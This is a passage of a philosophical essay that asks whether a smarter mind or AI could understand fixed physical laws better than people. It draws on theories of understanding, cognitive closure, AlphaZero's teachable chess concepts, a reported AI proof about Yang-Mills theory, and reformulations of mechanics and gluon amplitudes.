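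The fifth condition, about fit, is more awkward because intelligence can make fit worse. Einstein thought that quantum mechanics clashed with his theories of relativity, since measuring one particle seemed to affect another at a distance with nothing in between. Many of his colleagues saw no such clash, so they scored higher than he did on this condition, but it would be strange to conclude that they understood the theory better. Supposing for the sake of argument that Einstein was right about the world, Hubert and Malfatti suggest that he may have understood the theory better overall while scoring worse on fit. A smarter mind could likewise find that our fixed laws clash with its other beliefs, at least for a while. If the laws are correct, it would have to give up some of those beliefs.

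Hubert and Malfatti also think de Regt leaves out part of understanding a theory, which is knowing what the world consists of if the theory is true. A person who knows only that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature can make good predictions, but she doesn't know what is pushing on the walls. Some physicists may be in a similar position with quantum mechanics, which they apply very successfully while disagreeing about what it describes. This suggests that a smarter mind could also understand fixed laws better by working out what they describe, since the equations could be complete and their interpretation still unclear.

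In another of their examples, a theory with 23 fundamental constants unifies quantum theory and gravity. A thousand years later, scientists find a theory with only 3 constants that makes exactly the same predictions. Hubert and Malfatti think it would be very odd to deny that the later theory gives better understanding. They are probably right, but this may not be a case of understanding the same law better. The original theory leaves 23 numbers unexplained, and if the new one accounts for them with 3, it describes something about the world that the old one did not.

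Hubert and Malfatti say that ideal understanding, the highest level, may be unreachable in practice. It does not require omniscience, since a person could ideally understand one phenomenon and know little about others. They also argue that she might not know she had reached it, because it requires very strong justification but not certainty. Others would wrongly believe they had reached it. So even if physicists feel they understand falling bodies completely, this is weak evidence that a smarter mind would have nothing to add.

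### The problem behind a theory

Karl Popper, from whom Deutsch takes his picture of how explanations arise, thought that understanding a theory includes knowing the problem it was meant to solve. He called this problem, together with the existing theories that had failed to deal with it, the "problem situation". Gupta and Pruthi (2026) apply his idea to AI in *Beyond World Models*. They ask whether an AI model understands a system if it internally represents the system's parts and how they change.

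Gupta and Pruthi use Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom as an example. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and that an atom gives off light when an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one. Somebody could picture or simulate all of this and still find it bizarre that electrons are restricted to certain orbits. The restriction makes more sense once one knows that heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies, while the older physics predicted a continuous spread. Bohr needed discrete orbits to get discrete frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that an AI model could simulate the jumps without grasping what they explain. They claim only that such a simulation is not enough for understanding, which leaves open whether AI models can understand.

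Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that the simulation could include the spectral lines, and even the reasons for the theory. They answer that if a "world model" can contain anything, the claim that world models amount to understanding can't be refuted. That is a fair answer to people who make this claim about AI, but it doesn't show that knowing the problem differs in kind from knowing more facts.

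The useful part of Popper's idea is probably the logical part, which concerns what a law explains and what would go wrong without it. A smarter mind could find more of this than people have, including solutions to problems that nobody has yet posed. If the problem situation is instead a matter of history, people already know most of it, and greater intelligence would add little. A brilliant mind given the finished laws but not their history might even understand them less well than a physics student does. That seems wrong, because such a mind could work out for itself that Bohr's orbits yield sharp frequencies and that continuous ones would not. It is hard to see what it would lack if it had never heard of Bohr.

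### Is it only more knowledge or more skill?

A skeptic could say that "better understanding" is just more knowledge or more skill. On Kelp's and Khalifa's accounts, the smarter mind knows more explanations and more links between them. The link between force and energy, for example, is a consequence of Newton's law that a teacher can write on a blackboard. On de Regt's account, the smarter mind has more skill. If knowledge takes only time and memory, and skill takes only practice, a smarter mind would just reach the same understanding sooner, as Deutsch says.

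The litmus example is a partial answer about knowledge. A person can memorize every link and still make no use of them. Newman says that memorizing a single grandmaster game does not give someone an understanding of how to win one. The philosopher Josh Hunt goes further, arguing from equivalent theories that a person's understanding can improve without a new explanation. But the skeptic can reply that the memorizer just lacks a skill, the ability to draw the inferences herself.

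De Regt would agree that someone who understands better only has more skill, but he would not see this as an objection. He writes in the abstract of *Scientific understanding* (2015) that understanding phenomena consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. If so, having more of this skill is what it means to understand better, just as playing better is what makes someone a better pianist.

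Kelp disagrees, and gives the example of a being that knows everything but is entirely passive. It cannot make inferences or predictions, but it does not need to because it already knows all the results. Kelp finds it plausible that this being understands everything. If he is right, understanding does not require skill.

The example is less convincing than it first seems. Kelp has to assume that the being's knowledge is well connected, since otherwise the being would be like the person with the litmus paper. But in well-connected knowledge some beliefs rest on others, and it is hard to see how they could in a mind that can't draw inferences. In any case, a mind with limited memory can't store every consequence of a law. It has to work most of them out when it needs them, so it can't have much of the knowledge Kelp describes without being able to draw inferences.

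Skill also involves more than speed. One person may see at once, without calculating, why the two thrown balls land equally fast, while another with quicker arithmetic and a better memory might still miss the reason. So at any given time, two minds with equal speed and memory can differ in how well they understand the same law.

Deutsch can accept this, since he would say that the neighbor could learn the relevant idea but has not yet done so. None of these definitions shows that he is wrong, because they describe what a person has when she understands better without settling whether everyone could acquire it. In De Regt's account, intelligibility depends on a person's skills and background knowledge, which leaves open whether people could learn every skill that a smarter mind might have.

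De Regt and his colleagues have been developing a benchmark to measure degrees of understanding in humans and machines, partly by asking what would happen if circumstances were different. If a machine answered such questions about a familiar law better than any physicist, and without exact calculation, then by de Regt's criterion it would seem to understand the law better than we do. Yet he told Brain Inspired that he still hesitates to call a machine's success on such questions "real understanding." If he is right to hesitate, understanding must involve more than the skills he would test.

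## The view that a smarter mind could have ideas people cannot

Some philosophers and scientists suspect that no person could learn certain ideas, perhaps including some about known physical laws, however good the teacher. Philosophers call a mind's inability to form such ideas cognitive closure. It differs from missing the link between force and energy, which a person can be taught.

### Why a mind might have limits

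The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He wrote that a mind is closed to a property or a theory if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of it. He expects people to have such limits because minds, like bodies, are products of evolution, and every other animal mind we know of has them. What is closed to a rat "may be open to the mind of a monkey", and much that is open to us is closed to the monkey. It would be odd if humans were the only exception. McGinn does not think that things are supernatural or less real because some minds are closed to them.

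McGinn's most useful example is an imaginary mind that can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived. David Hume thought human minds work like this, but McGinn thinks he was wrong about people, though perhaps right about dogs and monkeys. Such a mind could never think of an atom. Suppose it studies the sealed container of gas from the previous section. It can measure the temperature and pressure, find the rule that connects them and predict the pressure as accurately as anyone. It can even wonder why heating the gas makes it push harder. But it can't work out that invisible molecules are hitting the walls, and a faster brain or a bigger notebook wouldn't help.

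McGinn and Deutsch disagree about what a mind can guess. Deutsch's universal explainer can guess at anything, while McGinn's imaginary mind can guess only from a limited stock of ideas. McGinn applied this notion to consciousness. He argued that we can observe experience but not the brain through introspection, and the brain but not experience through perception, and that neither can lead us to whatever connects them. One can reject that argument and still agree with him that human concepts have limits somewhere.

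The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. His example is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one in which it must turn at every prime-numbered junction. In *The Mysteries of Nature: How Deeply Hidden?* (2009), he argues that physics ran into a mystery in Newton's time. Galileo and Huygens had hoped to show that the world is a kind of machine, whose parts push on one another, because people find machines intelligible. But Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd. Chomsky thinks that scientists never solved this difficulty and instead lowered their aims, from showing that the world is intelligible to finding intelligible theories of it. He quotes Hume's view that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to "that obscurity, in which they ever did and ever will remain".

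If Chomsky is right, people could have a complete set of correct laws and still not understand the world those laws describe. They could find the laws intelligible in de Regt's sense, by using them fluently, but a smarter mind might understand more of the world itself.

But there may be nothing further to understand. People probably expect bodies to act only by contact because they are used to handling solid objects. If the world doesn't work that way, those who accept Newton's law have given up a false belief and aren't missing an explanation. (Einstein's theory of 1915 did replace the pull across empty space with curved space-time, but that is hardly easier to picture.) Another mind might find attraction at a distance as natural as a push, but that alone wouldn't show that it understood gravity better.

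Martin Rees has compared the limits of human understanding to the inability of apes and monkeys to understand quantum theory. He adds that human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, so it is remarkable that they can deal with atoms and galaxies at all, and nothing guarantees that they can deal with everything. A monkey also doesn't know that quantum theory exists, so people's failure to notice a gap in their understanding is poor evidence that there isn't one.

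The animal comparisons fit fixed laws less well than they fit science in general. Nobody can give a monkey the equations of quantum theory in a form it can use, but people, by assumption, already have the equations, know what each symbol stands for and can calculate with them. If there is something about the laws that people cannot understand, it must lie in what the equations imply, how those implications are connected, or what the equations describe. This claim is narrower than Rees's, and the comparison with monkeys provides little evidence about it.

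### Replies from Dennett and from physicists

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered McGinn and Chomsky in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He observed that a monkey understands neither the questions nor the answers, so it isn't even baffled. People who worry about a supposed mystery do understand the question, or they wouldn't be worried. Dennett asked for one clear case of an animal or a person who can be baffled by a question but would stay baffled even when given the true answer. Without such a case, he saw no evidence that people suffer from cognitive closure.

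McGinn's imaginary mind would be such a case, since it wonders about the gas and cannot conceive of molecules, but Dennett wanted a real example. His demand is reasonable for questions that people have already asked. It is less fair to Rees, who worries about questions that would never occur to us, because nobody could give an example of one.

Dennett based another reply on Chomsky's own linguistics. According to Chomsky, an English speaker can parse an endless variety of sentences, including ones nobody has said before. Dennett argued that if a mystery has a solution, then among all the books anyone could possibly write, one gives the best statement of that solution in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. He asked why, if people can understand all the sentences, they could not understand the book.

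This argument is clever but not very convincing. The person with the litmus paper understood each fact separately but barely understood the liquid, because she never put the facts together. A long book gives a reader many more chances to fail in that way. The claim that 500 pages would be enough is also a guess.

Physicists tend to answer from the history of their own subject. In a 2020 article that Deccan Herald reprinted, the New York Times asked several of them whether a machine could produce a theory that people can't understand. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied that the laws of nature do not look like that. Over the centuries they have turned out to rest on "fewer, deeper, simpler if more abstract, mathematical ideas". He said Newton would have no trouble catching up with contemporary physics if he came back from the dead, and that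 scores of other people do so in a four-year degree.

The remark about students is the stronger part of this argument. Quantum theory and relativity would have seemed preposterous to most people in Newton's day, and universities now teach them to twenty-year-olds. So an idea can be very hard to discover without being very hard to learn. Physicists know only the laws that people managed to find, and these would look learnable even if others were not, but that matters little here because we are assuming that the laws are already known. A more serious problem is that Arkani-Hamed was talking about laws, and simple laws can have complicated consequences, just as chess is hard to play well even though a child can learn the rules in an afternoon.

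Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for unifying two of the fundamental forces, told the same journalist that it was "a troubling thought" that people might not be smart enough to understand the final theory. But he suspected that they would then also not be smart enough to design a computer that could find it. That inference looks weak, because the people who designed the chess program AlphaZero could not have found its best moves themselves. They only needed to know how to build a program that would improve by playing against itself. The Harvard physicist Lisa Randall could readily imagine computers finding relationships that people don't know how to interpret, though she thought this was not really different from having measurements that nobody can yet explain.

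### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good small-scale model of fixed laws. The rules are complete and every player knows them, yet some players understand the game far better than others, and programs now play better than any person. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) uses chess to illustrate a worry about science. The strongest grandmasters can't always explain why a program chooses one move over another, and they trust the move because the program wins. Jeannot fears that AI systems will likewise produce theories that predict accurately but that no human can understand. People might then need AI to explain the theories as well as to find them.

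In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, published in PNAS in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could understand a program's ideas. They chose AlphaZero because it had learned chess from the rules, without seeing any human games, so it might have found ideas that people had missed.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play the program rated best than along inferior lines. They treated each pattern as an unnamed candidate for a concept the program uses, and kept only those that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted the program's own games better than it fitted human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and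 checked whether its choices in other such positions moved closer to the strong version's.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in the human half of the study. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then saw the moves AlphaZero had calculated for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

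The study included only four grandmasters. If the training had no effect and each was as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would improve by luck one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing the program's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up. Finally, it measured success by whether a player chose AlphaZero's move. A player could do that by learning the kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose, without understanding the reason for it.

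The teachability check matters most for the question of closure because it removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. If AlphaZero has any concepts that people can't learn either, one would expect to find them among those removed. So the experiment cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. It does suggest that some concepts were new to the world's best players, who could still learn them from a few worked examples. This differs from the case of the ape, which does not get better at quantum theory when somebody shows it the answers.

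### The proof that Yang-Mills theory exists

An example closer to the case of physical laws came in the autumn of 2026. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe three of the four fundamental forces, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains. Electromagnetism uses the simplest version, and the two nuclear forces use more complicated ones. Physicists apply these theories using well-tested approximations and simulations, and the predictions agree extremely well with experiment. But nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. When mathematicians ask whether quantum Yang-Mills theory "exists", they are asking whether any mathematical object satisfies a suitable list of axioms and deserves the name.

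This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The whole problem, as Douglas (2004) states it in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, is to prove that for any compact simple gauge group *G*, quantum Yang-Mills theory on four-dimensional space-time exists and has a mass gap Δ > 0. The gauge group is the set of symmetries that distinguishes one Yang-Mills theory from another. A mass gap means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass Δ greater than zero.

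On October 26, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved the existence half. The proof does not establish the mass gap. A committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof and, according to the newspaper Mint, declared itself satisfied on November 10. The formal version is about a million lines of Lean code. The version in ordinary mathematical prose is 1,147 pages, more than twice the length of Dennett's imaginary book, and the committee members said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

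The physicists could accept a proof they didn't fully understand because a computer had checked every step of the Lean version. But the computer could not check whether the final theorem was the one people had wanted. In a November 3 statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones and the formal version with the informal one. A later statement by Douglas and colleagues reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang-Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. So the committee had worked out carefully what the proof established, but did not yet understand why it was true.

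The mathematical physicist Peter Woit thinks they were too generous. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless one also establishes properties of the result. A compactness argument for a physical theory shows that some selection from a series of approximations approaches a limit, but not that there is only one limit or what the limit is like. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never settles down, but because it stays within bounds, a theorem guarantees that one can select terms that do. One selection gives 1 and another gives −1. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind of compactness argument.

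Woit questions whether the theorem counts as half of the prize problem, not whether it is correct. He and the committee may both be partly right, because a construction could pass good tests for being a Yang-Mills theory and still leave open much of what we would like to know about it. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and is also one of the five physicists who accepted the result, which is some reason to doubt Woit's reading of the exclusion.

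The committee withheld the written argument for a month, so outsiders could not judge it. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25, marking each item as unassessed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit confirms that the 1,147 pages are now public and calls them "slop". He adds that they also cover two other theories, and that the committee's assessments of those theories are highly incomplete.

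In Mint's article, Witten, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but says it is unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's program but no obvious obstacle. He thinks that "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s.

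If Witten is right, the field was short of people like Balaban, not missing a concept. 4 gravitons gives a similar picture of the field before AI: most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. Even Woit, who disagrees with the committee about almost everything else, sees few new ideas in the material. So this proof is better evidence about whether people can keep up with a very long argument than about whether they can grasp an alien idea. A proof of the mass gap might be a better test of the second, but Witten knows of no earlier work that would give an AI a similar start on it, and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

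### Unable to follow, or not yet

By December 5, people outside the committee had had the written proof for ten days, and would have had to read about 115 pages a day to finish it. The Lean code would take nearly a year to read at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. Nobody yet claims to understand the proof fully, but they have had so little time that this is almost no evidence of cognitive closure.

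The length of a proof alone wouldn't be evidence that it contains ideas people cannot have. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than ten thousand pages across hundreds of articles. Few people, if any, have ever had all of it in their heads, but nobody concludes that group theory is beyond the human mind, since people produced the proof.

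Some of the difficulty comes from bad exposition. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained about AI laboratories' handling of their results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes many of the laboratories' papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". It also reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and the accompanying Lean code. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who tried to use the paper to understand the code, or the code to understand the paper, would have got stuck because the two did not match, not because of any limit on human concepts.

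Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, worries instead that people will stop making the effort. He told Metz, in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, that solving a problem often teaches you something, and that letting AI do it is like having machines lift the weights for you at the gym. He was talking in September about the Navier–Stokes proof, but the remark also applies to Yang-Mills. He also compared OpenAI to a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall. Other people then take that path and spend less time looking for new ones.

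Tao isn't saying that people can't get to the waterfall. But if he is right, a generation that had never done the exercise might fail to follow a machine's proofs, and this could look just like closure from the outside. So a fair test of closure needs readers who have trained for it and are willing to work.

Where such readers get stuck would help show whether the proof is only long or uses a concept people lack. If it is only long, a group can divide it up, and each member can master a part and explain it to the others. The explanations should get shorter over the years, and students should start to use the method on problems the machine never considered, much as the grandmasters applied what they had learned to new positions. If people lack a concept, dividing the work won't help. Reader after reader will come to the same definition and check that the steps following it are valid, but have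 no idea what the definition is for. They might apply it to a new case by following the rules mechanically, but they would never see for themselves where it was worth applying.

Even that could be the fault of a poor explanation. Researchers could test this by giving the same explanation to other AI systems that had not seen the proof and worked on different principles. If those systems soon used the idea well on new problems, while able people still could not after years of teaching, a poor explanation would be a less likely cause. Nobody has run an experiment like this on a result in physics.

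People would still be better placed than the monkey, which could not learn quantum theory through any chain of definitions. A Lean proof defines each new term using earlier ones, down to a small foundation that people wrote and understand. So if a machine can prove something in Lean about the fixed laws, people can at least state it in terms they know.

However, a person may be able to state a concept without being able to think with it. If a concept's shortest definition took ten thousand lines, a patient person could check whether a given object falls under it, but could never use it as we use "energy", to see at a glance why two thrown balls land equally fast. Deutsch would call this a shortage of working memory that technology can fix. McGinn's view requires a concept that people could not think with even if they had the extra memory. If such a concept exists, people might know it only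 as a term in a machine's proofs that keeps leading to correct answers but that nobody can learn to use.

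## Whether rewriting the same law adds understanding

Joseph-Louis Lagrange, in 1788, and William Rowan Hamilton, in the 1830s, each rewrote Newton's mechanics using quantities that Newton had not used, and physics students now learn all three versions. The versions are reformulations of one another, so they make the same predictions and the same claims about the world. If someone understands the planets better after learning Hamilton's version, then understanding can grow while the law stays fixed, and a smarter mind might have versions far better than ours. But if Hamilton's version only makes the calculations easier, a mind that finds all calculations easy would gain nothing from it.

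### One planet, two formulations

Suppose a planet of mass *m* orbits a sun of mass *M* that is so heavy we can treat it as fixed. The orbit lies in a plane, so the planet's distance *r* from the sun and its angle φ around the sun determine its position. Let *u* be the rate of change of *r* and ω the rate of change of φ. The planet's kinetic energy is ½*m*(*u*² + *r*²ω²). Its potential energy is *V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant.

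Lagrange's version starts from a single function, the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

*L* = ½*m*(*u*² + *r*²ω²) − *V*(*r*)

One rule turns this function into equations of motion. For the angle, the rule is

d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂ω) = ∂*L*/∂φ

and for the distance it has *u* and *r* in place of ω and φ. The angle φ doesn't appear in *L*, because the strength of the sun's pull depends only on distance. So the right side is zero, and ∂*L*/∂ω, which works out as *mr*²ω, never changes. This quantity is the planet's angular momentum, *J*. Because it is constant, the planet must go around more slowly when it is farther out. Earth is about 3 percent farther from the sun in early July than in early January, and it moves about 3 percent more slowly.

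Hamilton's version replaces the two rates with two momenta, *p* = *mu* and *J* = *mr*²ω. Its central function, the Hamiltonian, is here the total energy:

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + *J*²/2*mr*² + *V*(*r*)

Each coordinate changes at a rate equal to the derivative of *H* with respect to its momentum, and each momentum changes at minus the derivative of *H* with respect to its coordinate. Again φ is absent, so *J* is constant. But now we can simply write in the value of *J* as a fixed number, which leaves only the distance and its momentum:

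*H* = *p*²/2*m* + *V*ₑ(*r*), where *V*ₑ(*r*) = *J*²/2*mr*² − *GMm*/*r*

Physicists call *V*ₑ the effective potential. The planet's distance from the sun changes like the position of a bead sliding without friction along a track whose height is *V*ₑ. Halving the distance multiplies the first term by four but the second only by two, so the track rises steeply close to the sun. Farther out, it dips into a valley, then climbs slowly back toward zero.

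Anyone who can picture this track can see which orbits are possible without solving an equation. A bead resting at the bottom of the valley corresponds to a planet in a circular orbit, at a distance of *J*²/*GMm*². A bead with a little more energy slides back and forth, so the planet moves between a nearest and a farthest distance. If the energy is zero or more, the bead climbs out and never returns, just as some comets leave the sun for good. The wall also shows why a planet with any angular momentum can't reach the center of the sun, if we treat the sun as a point.

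The Lagrangian doesn't allow the same shortcut. If we replace ω with *J*/*mr*² in *L*, the term with *J* has the wrong sign, and the wall turns into a bottomless pit. This happens because we get the equation for the distance by varying *r* while holding ω fixed, but the substitution holds *J* fixed. If we work out the equation for the distance first and substitute afterwards, we get the same motion as the bead on the track. So a person who uses Lagrange's version can also find the valley, but has to take one more step and avoid substituting too early.

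### Hunt's argument that explanation is not enough

Kareem Khalifa measures understanding by how completely a person grasps the correct explanations. He thinks a good theory of explanation covers everything philosophically important about understanding why something happens. If a critic says understanding also takes skill, Khalifa can reply that explaining takes the same skill. In *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, Hunt (2020) looks for a counterexample that doesn't depend on skill, and one of his main cases is the pair of formulations above.

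Hunt argues that two people can differ in understanding without differing in the explanation they grasp. For a well-behaved class of systems, which includes our planet, we can translate Lagrange's version into Hamilton's and back without losing any physical information, so the two versions describe the same facts. Many philosophers hold that the explanation of an event consists of the facts responsible for it, and on that view both versions give the same explanation. Yet a person can understand an orbit through the Lagrangian and know nothing of the Hamiltonian.

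That last step needs more support. Someone might understand an orbit from a French textbook and be unable to read the German translation, but we wouldn't say that the two books offer different understandings of the orbit. Hunt knows that some rewriting is trivial, such as writing "V" for "5" everywhere or using mirror-image coordinates. He therefore adds the test that a reformulation matters if it changes what a person needs to know, or what is enough for them to know, to solve a problem.

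Multiplication gives a simple example of what he means. To find the size of −7 × 12, ignoring its sign, we can multiply to get −84 and then drop the minus sign, or drop the minus sign first and multiply 7 by 12. The second method shows that we never needed to know the signs. In the same way, Hamilton's version makes it clear that once we know *J*, we don't need the angle or its rate of change to find the planet's distance.

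Some philosophers would deny that the two versions give the same explanation. Jill North has argued that the Hamiltonian version is more fundamental, and Erik Curiel that classical mechanics is really Lagrangian. Hunt replies that Khalifa can't easily use this objection, because his strategy depends on accepting many kinds of explanation as equally good, but this reply doesn't apply to North or Curiel. If either of them is right, one version describes the structure of the world better than the other, and there is even more to gain from finding the right way to write a law whose predictions we already have.

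The bigger gap between Hunt's conclusion and the question about smarter minds is that he shows two formulations can give different understandings, but not that either is better. Hamilton's version is handier for removing a variable, and Lagrange's is often handier for problems with awkward coordinates. It is safer to claim that a person who knows both understands an orbit better than a person who knows only one. A smarter mind might then understand the laws better because it knew many formulations and moved easily among them.

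### Is the gain only convenience?

A skeptic can accept all this and still say that the example of the bead on its track shows only that rewriting the law saves work. Laplace's intelligence doesn't need to save work, so it would lose nothing by sticking to Newton's equations.

The best reply comes from a case in chemistry that Hunt, in *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, works through in detail. A nickel ion by itself has five outer orbitals, the states that its outer electrons can occupy, and all five have the same energy. When six water molecules surround the ion, at the corners of an octahedron, the five orbitals split into a group of three with one energy and a group of two with another. The gap between the groups helps explain why this combination is green. (With ammonia in place of water, it is purple.)

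A chemist can find the grouping by calculating the energies of the five orbitals and seeing that three are equal and the other two are equal to each other. She can also use group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to derive the grouping from the shape of the octahedron before calculating any energies. With group theory she still has to calculate how large the gap is, but she knows that any other octahedral arrangement of the same kind would split the five orbitals into the same two groups.

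Both chemists rely on the same facts about the ion, and both get the right answer. But the first could calculate the energies for a thousand other compounds, at any speed, and still not know that symmetry alone determines the grouping. Hunt regards this as an objective feature of the theory, since symmetry is enough no matter who is doing the chemistry.

The skeptic may answer that the second chemist just knows one more thing, a mathematical truth about octahedra and orbitals. That seems correct, and it weakens the claim that rewriting a law is merely convenient, because this truth is worth knowing even for someone who can calculate instantly. It also means that a teacher can pass on the gain, as Deutsch would expect.

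Feynman valued equivalent theories because they help physicists find new ones, a reason that mostly doesn't apply if the laws are already complete. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he says that any good theoretical physicist knows "six or seven different theoretical representations for exactly the same physics". In a part of his Nobel lecture quoted in *Diversity and Field Theory*, he says that equivalent theories make the same predictions but are "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to get from them to a new theory, because each suggests different changes.

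Two other stories in the lecture do bear on fixed laws. Feynman had found a third way to write quantum mechanics, equivalent to Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's, in which one adds up a contribution from every path a particle might take. The usual theory of light and electrons at the time divided the electromagnetic field into two parts, and observers moving at different speeds would divide it differently, so the theory obeyed relativity but didn't appear to. Feynman said one could see "right away" that his own version obeyed it. Besides saving effort, his version shows why all observers will agree, before anyone calculates what they see.

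Feynman's other story is about the physicist Slotnick, who had spent six months calculating how an electron scatters off a neutron in the special case where the electron transfers no momentum. Feynman used his new method to solve the problem for any momentum transfer in one evening, and called it his moment of triumph. The method did for him roughly what a brain running a hundred times as fast would have done for Slotnick, and other physicists could then learn it. A skeptic can fairly call this convenience, but speed is hard to separate from insight when an insight can be what makes a person fast.

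### Too many diagrams

Feynman's method included drawing diagrams, each of which stands for one term in the calculation of a scattering amplitude. A few diagrams often give a good answer for electrons and light, but for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, the number of diagrams soon becomes unmanageable.

Gluons interact directly with one another, three or four at a time. The first approximation to a collision uses only "tree" diagrams, which have no closed loops. A collision involving four gluons, counting those that go in and those that come out, has four such diagrams. In three of them the gluons meet at two three-way junctions, and in the other all four meet at a single point. A fifth gluon can attach to any line, or to any three-way junction, which then becomes a four-way one. Each of the first three diagrams has five lines and two three-way junctions, so the fifth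 gluon can attach in seven places. The last diagram has only its four lines, so it can attach in four. That makes 3 × 7 + 4 = 25 diagrams for five gluons. Bigger diagrams have more places to attach the next gluon, so the growth speeds up, to 220 diagrams for six gluons, 2,485 for seven, and 10,525,900 for ten.

In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed that one important set of these sums has a very short answer. A gluon's helicity says which way it spins relative to its direction of motion, and it can be plus or minus. If gluons *r* and *s* have minus helicity and all the others have plus, then, leaving out a constant and the condition that momentum is conserved, the amplitude is

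⟨*rs*⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ ⋯ ⟨*n*1⟩)

Each bracket, such as ⟨12⟩, is a number calculated from the momenta of the two gluons named in it. The formula applies to one ordering of the gluons, and physicists add up the orderings, weighted by the gluons' "color" charges, to get the full amplitude. For ten gluons, the formula's denominator still has only ten factors.

The laws were the same in 1986 as in 1985, but when millions of terms reduce to one, physicists tend to suspect that they have been looking at the laws in the wrong way. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) say that such cancellations show our present understanding of the quantum laws to be "seriously incomplete" and call for a more efficient formulation. These physicists, who use the law every day, come close to the view that one law can be understood better or worse.

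### The amplitudes that should have been zero

The Parke-Taylor formula requires two gluons of minus helicity. Physicists often presumed that the tree amplitude is zero when there is only one, and there is a standard argument for this.

Each gluon has a polarization vector, which describes the direction in which its field oscillates. The formula for this vector contains an arbitrary reference quantity that can't affect the final answer, so we can choose it to make the product of any two polarization vectors zero. In each term of the amplitude, every polarization vector is multiplied by either a momentum or another polarization vector. A tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 factors of momentum for the *n* polarization vectors, so at least two of them must be multiplied together. Every term is therefore zero, and the amplitude vanishes.

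This argument fails if it involves division by zero. With the chosen reference quantity, the polarization vector of each plus gluon has a bracket ⟨1*a*⟩ in its denominator, where gluon 1 is the one with minus helicity and *a* is the plus gluon. If that bracket is zero, the choice is not allowed. Guevara and colleagues show that the amplitude can be nonzero when all the brackets ⟨*ij*⟩ are zero, an arrangement they call half-collinear.

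The name comes from writing a massless particle's momentum as a product of two simpler objects, called spinors. In ordinary space-time, each of a particle's spinors determines the other, so gluons that are aligned in one are aligned in both and travel in the same direction. In Klein space, a hypothetical space-time with two dimensions of space and two of time, the spinors are independent, so gluons can be aligned in the first and differ in the second. The same can happen in ordinary calculations if physicists let the momenta be complex numbers.

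Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, confirm that single-minus amplitudes vanish identically in ordinary space-time, so no particle collider will detect this effect. They also explain why so many people had missed the exception. Physicists usually write down amplitudes for typical momenta and leave out contributions that appear only at special alignments of the momenta, although the standard Feynman rules imply them. For most amplitudes this keeps the interesting part, but for single-minus amplitudes the part they keep is zero and the omitted contribution is the whole amplitude.

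Brandhuber and colleagues point to a precedent for using an amplitude that exists only in an imaginary space-time. Amplitudes for three gluons also vanish in ordinary space-time, and physicists start from them to build the amplitudes that colliders test.

### What the physicists did and what the models did

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara suspected that single-minus amplitudes are sometimes nonzero, contrary to the usual presumption. Guevara worked out a very complicated expression for the amplitudes, but they couldn't simplify it. In the spring of 2025 they gave it to ChatGPT, which, Strominger said, "just fumbled".

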